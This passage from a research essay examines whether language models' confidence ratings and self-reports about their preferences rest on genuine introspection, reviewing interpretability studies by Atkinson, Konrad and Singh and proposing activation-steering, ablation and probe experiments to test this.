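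These studies measured the probabilities of answers, not the ratings a model states when asked. No published study appears to have combined a verified change in knowledge, ratings the model was not trained to give, and a control for familiar wording.

### A lag without a stored belief

A report can lag behind learning for another reason. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had five randomly chosen preferences. For example, when choosing a washing machine for Gregor Samsa, the model had to weigh noise, price and other features. An option's value was

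$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}},$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value on feature $i$, $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the limits of that feature, and $p_i$ is how much the character cares about it, from −100 to 100. The training showed only pairs of options and the right choice, never the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state how heavily it had weighed each feature.

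| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with intended preferences | Correlation of stated preferences with choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose, and its descriptions improved even though the researchers never trained it to give them. When they removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later version lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the first version did. They suggest that the model can report a preference only when the preference sits early enough in the network for existing verbal mechanisms to use it. Consistent with this, Qwen3 14B couldn't describe its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

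A lag in confidence after a model learns new facts wouldn't prove that it relies on a stored belief. The model might compute the rating with a mechanism that can't yet access those facts. Researchers could test this by teaching the same facts in early layers in one version of the model and in late layers in another. If the lag disappears in the early-layer version, the mechanism had lacked access to the facts. Atkinson and colleagues studied preferences, so their work applies to uncertainty only by analogy.

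### Rating many answers to one question

To test whether a model's confidence depends on the particular answer it gives, researchers could sample 50 answers to the hare question, group those with the same meaning, and ask the model in a fresh prompt to rate its confidence in one answer from each group. If the model judges correctness, it should give correct answers higher ratings on average, which would make the second term of the covariance positive.

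The number of samples matters because a question is useful only if the model gives both right and wrong answers to it. With a success rate of $p$ and $n$ independent answers, the chance of getting both kinds is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

If a model gets a question right 95% of the time, a sample of ten answers has a 40% chance of including both right and wrong answers, while a sample of 50 has a 92% chance. Wang and colleagues collected ten answers per question, so their samples would miss many of the rare errors on easy questions.

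The model might also rate a randomly sampled wrong answer lower because it is longer, more hedged or oddly worded, so the researchers should rewrite all the answers in the same short form before asking for ratings. They could then test whether the ratings contain information that token probabilities don't by comparing right and wrong answers that the model produced about equally often. If the right ones still got higher ratings, the ratings couldn't just be a readout of how likely the model was to produce each answer.

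On-request and answer-time computation both predict that ratings will follow the answer. Researchers could separate them by repeating Kumaran and colleagues' swaps of stored activations, but between two answers to the same question. Replacing the activations after "form" with those after "burrow" would keep the subject and its obscurity constant. If the rating for "form" then moved toward the rating for "burrow", the post-answer position would have to hold information about the answer itself.

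### Carrying an ability to another subject

If models have a general ability to judge answers, improving it in geography should also improve it in medicine. Researchers would train a model's ratings on geography questions alone, then test them on medical questions with the same format and spread of success rates. Earlier tests, such as those by Yax and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, did not match difficulty this way, so a weak result in a new subject might only mean that the subject was harder.

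When accuracy is matched across the two subjects, however, a model that gets 60% right in both could learn in geography to state 60% every time and then look perfectly calibrated in medicine. The test therefore has to use AUROC, which measures whether confidence tends to be higher on correct answers than on wrong ones.

A simple rule, such as giving low ratings to questions with rare names, might also transfer. To rule this out, researchers can choose medical questions that the model answers correctly equally often whether the names are rare or common. The rule would then not predict success on those questions, and any remaining gain would need another explanation. The same procedure works for question length and other obvious cues.

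An intervention could show whether the two subjects share a mechanism. The researchers would find a direction in the activations that separates high from low ratings in geography, scale it to length 1 and call it $u$. They would then remove it from the activations $r$ in both subjects:

$$r' = r - (r \cdot u)\,u.$$

If one ability serves both, removing $u$ should lower AUROC in both, and by more than removing a random direction does. A lower average rating isn't enough evidence, because $u$ might only represent a tendency to output high numbers. Researchers can control for this by asking for the chance that the answer is wrong. Adding more of $u$ should then lower the number if $u$ represents confidence and raise it if $u$ represents a tendency to output high numbers.

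Even a positive result would leave some doubt about how general the ability is. Two subjects might both rely on a mechanism for recalling facts that isn't used to judge calculations, so the experiment would need subjects that differ in more than topic.

### Different mechanisms, identical reports

A deeper limit is that different mechanisms can produce exactly the same reports. Konrad (2026), in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, makes this argument formally for reports about interventions on a model's activations. Researchers observe

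$$P(R \mid C, D, I),$$

the probability of a report $R$ given the prompt $C$, the examples in it $D$ and the named intervention $I$. A grounded report depends on the internal state that the intervention produces. A prompt-bound report depends only on the text and the intervention's name. For any grounded mechanism, one can construct a prompt-bound mechanism that draws its reports at random from the same distribution. No number of accurate reports can tell the two apart.

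An enormous table with a confidence rating for every question and answer could reproduce any model's confidence reports. To rule out such a table, researchers have to change the model's internal state while keeping the text the same. They can also keep the state constant and change the surrounding text.

Konrad's experiment takes the second approach. Three open models first answered prompts while Konrad pushed their activations toward joy, anger, fear or calm. Without any push, the models then had to predict what they would say under a named emotion. Some prompts included examples from the wrong emotion, such as angry answers before a question about joy. Konrad measured how many words each prediction shared with the answer given under the wrong emotion, minus how many it shared with the answer given under the right one, adjusted for length.

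| Examples in the prompt | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four from the wrong emotion | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.114 |

The wrong examples shifted all three models toward the wrong answer. The effect was small compared with the score for a perfect copy of the right answer, which is between −0.75 and −0.96, depending on the model. When the models had to correctly identify which emotion the examples came from, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

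The formal argument in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* is stronger than the experiment. The models made their predictions in a separate run from the one in which their state was altered, so they had no altered state to inspect. They had to guess, and it is unsurprising that they used the examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model ignores a state it is in. But the test would adapt well to confidence. Researchers could keep a question and answer fixed, precede them with other answers rated high or low, and measure how much the model's confidence rating changes.

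Text alone can also explain results that seem to require access to activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines experiments in which a model learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from its own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input text did equally well. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the model couldn't rely on the meaning of the task, its performance fell close to guessing. Every design above should therefore include a classifier that sees only the question and answer, to measure how well the text alone predicts the rating.

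Singh and colleagues also argue that private information isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense. For example, a model uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, but nobody calls that introspection. They want evidence of a second process that represents the first and can fail independently of it, for instance by giving a correct answer a badly wrong rating. Steering Gemma just after its answer doesn't quite supply this evidence, because the answer was already written and couldn't have changed.

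### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues reasoned that if a model's account of its choices is grounded, the same parts of the model should drive both the choices and the account. This can be tested without relying on what the account says. To give the models a new character, they added a small set of trained weights to both the earlier and later versions of their 32-billion-weight model. This gave them 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their preferences.

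Researchers estimated how much each small set of weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns using cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the sets that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer sets than inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the full effect.

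This is good evidence of a shared cause, but it distinguishes groups better than individual models, because similarity varied widely among the accurate reporters and the two groups overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as evidence that a report is accurate, but they don't treat low similarity as evidence that it is inaccurate. A model with low similarity might still be right by luck or by another method. In the main comparison, all the accurate reporters came from the version with more training, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect training length.

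The same weights produce the model's choices and its description of its preferences, but this shared cause also doesn't make the description fresh in the strong sense. The description still draws on standing preferences, which the model learned before the conversation began.

The method could still help with the knowledge-change design. Researchers could use a small set of added weights to teach a model the answer "form", then find which of those weights make it give that answer and which raise its rating. If largely the same weights did both, the higher rating would probably depend on the new knowledge. Causal bypassing would be more plausible if the weights were different, though a separate process for judging answers could produce a similar pattern.

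### Spare routes and unused information

Intervening on one part of a model at a time can miss an effect. Anand saved the weight changes that one editing method had made in five layers of Qwen and tested them in different combinations. Applying all five shrank the spread of the model's preferences to 0.62 of its original value. Applying any one alone left the spread between 0.97 and 1.03, so a researcher who tested only single layers would have concluded that none of them mattered. Removing any one from the full set undid only about half of the effect.

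Gemma appears to hold overlapping assessments of its confidence at the last answer token and at the line break, so disabling one may barely change its ratings while the other remains. Disabling both makes a null result more informative, but disabling more of the model also makes it more likely that ratings change because the model is damaged.

Probes have the opposite weakness, in that they can detect information the model doesn't use to produce the rating, as one did at the token after Gemma's line break. Researchers can test for this by changing what the probe detects and seeing whether the rating changes, but they also have to check that they haven't altered the model's tendency to give large numbers or how it represents the subject of the question.

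Some mixtures of answer-time and on-request computation would still be hard to separate. A model could assess its answer as it finishes writing, store the result, and revise that result while reading the request for a rating. Steering the stored result would change the rating, as answer-time computation predicts, but so would hiding the answer from the request, as on-request computation predicts. The experiments could show that both routes matter, but the estimated share of each would depend on how much one route can compensate for losing the other.
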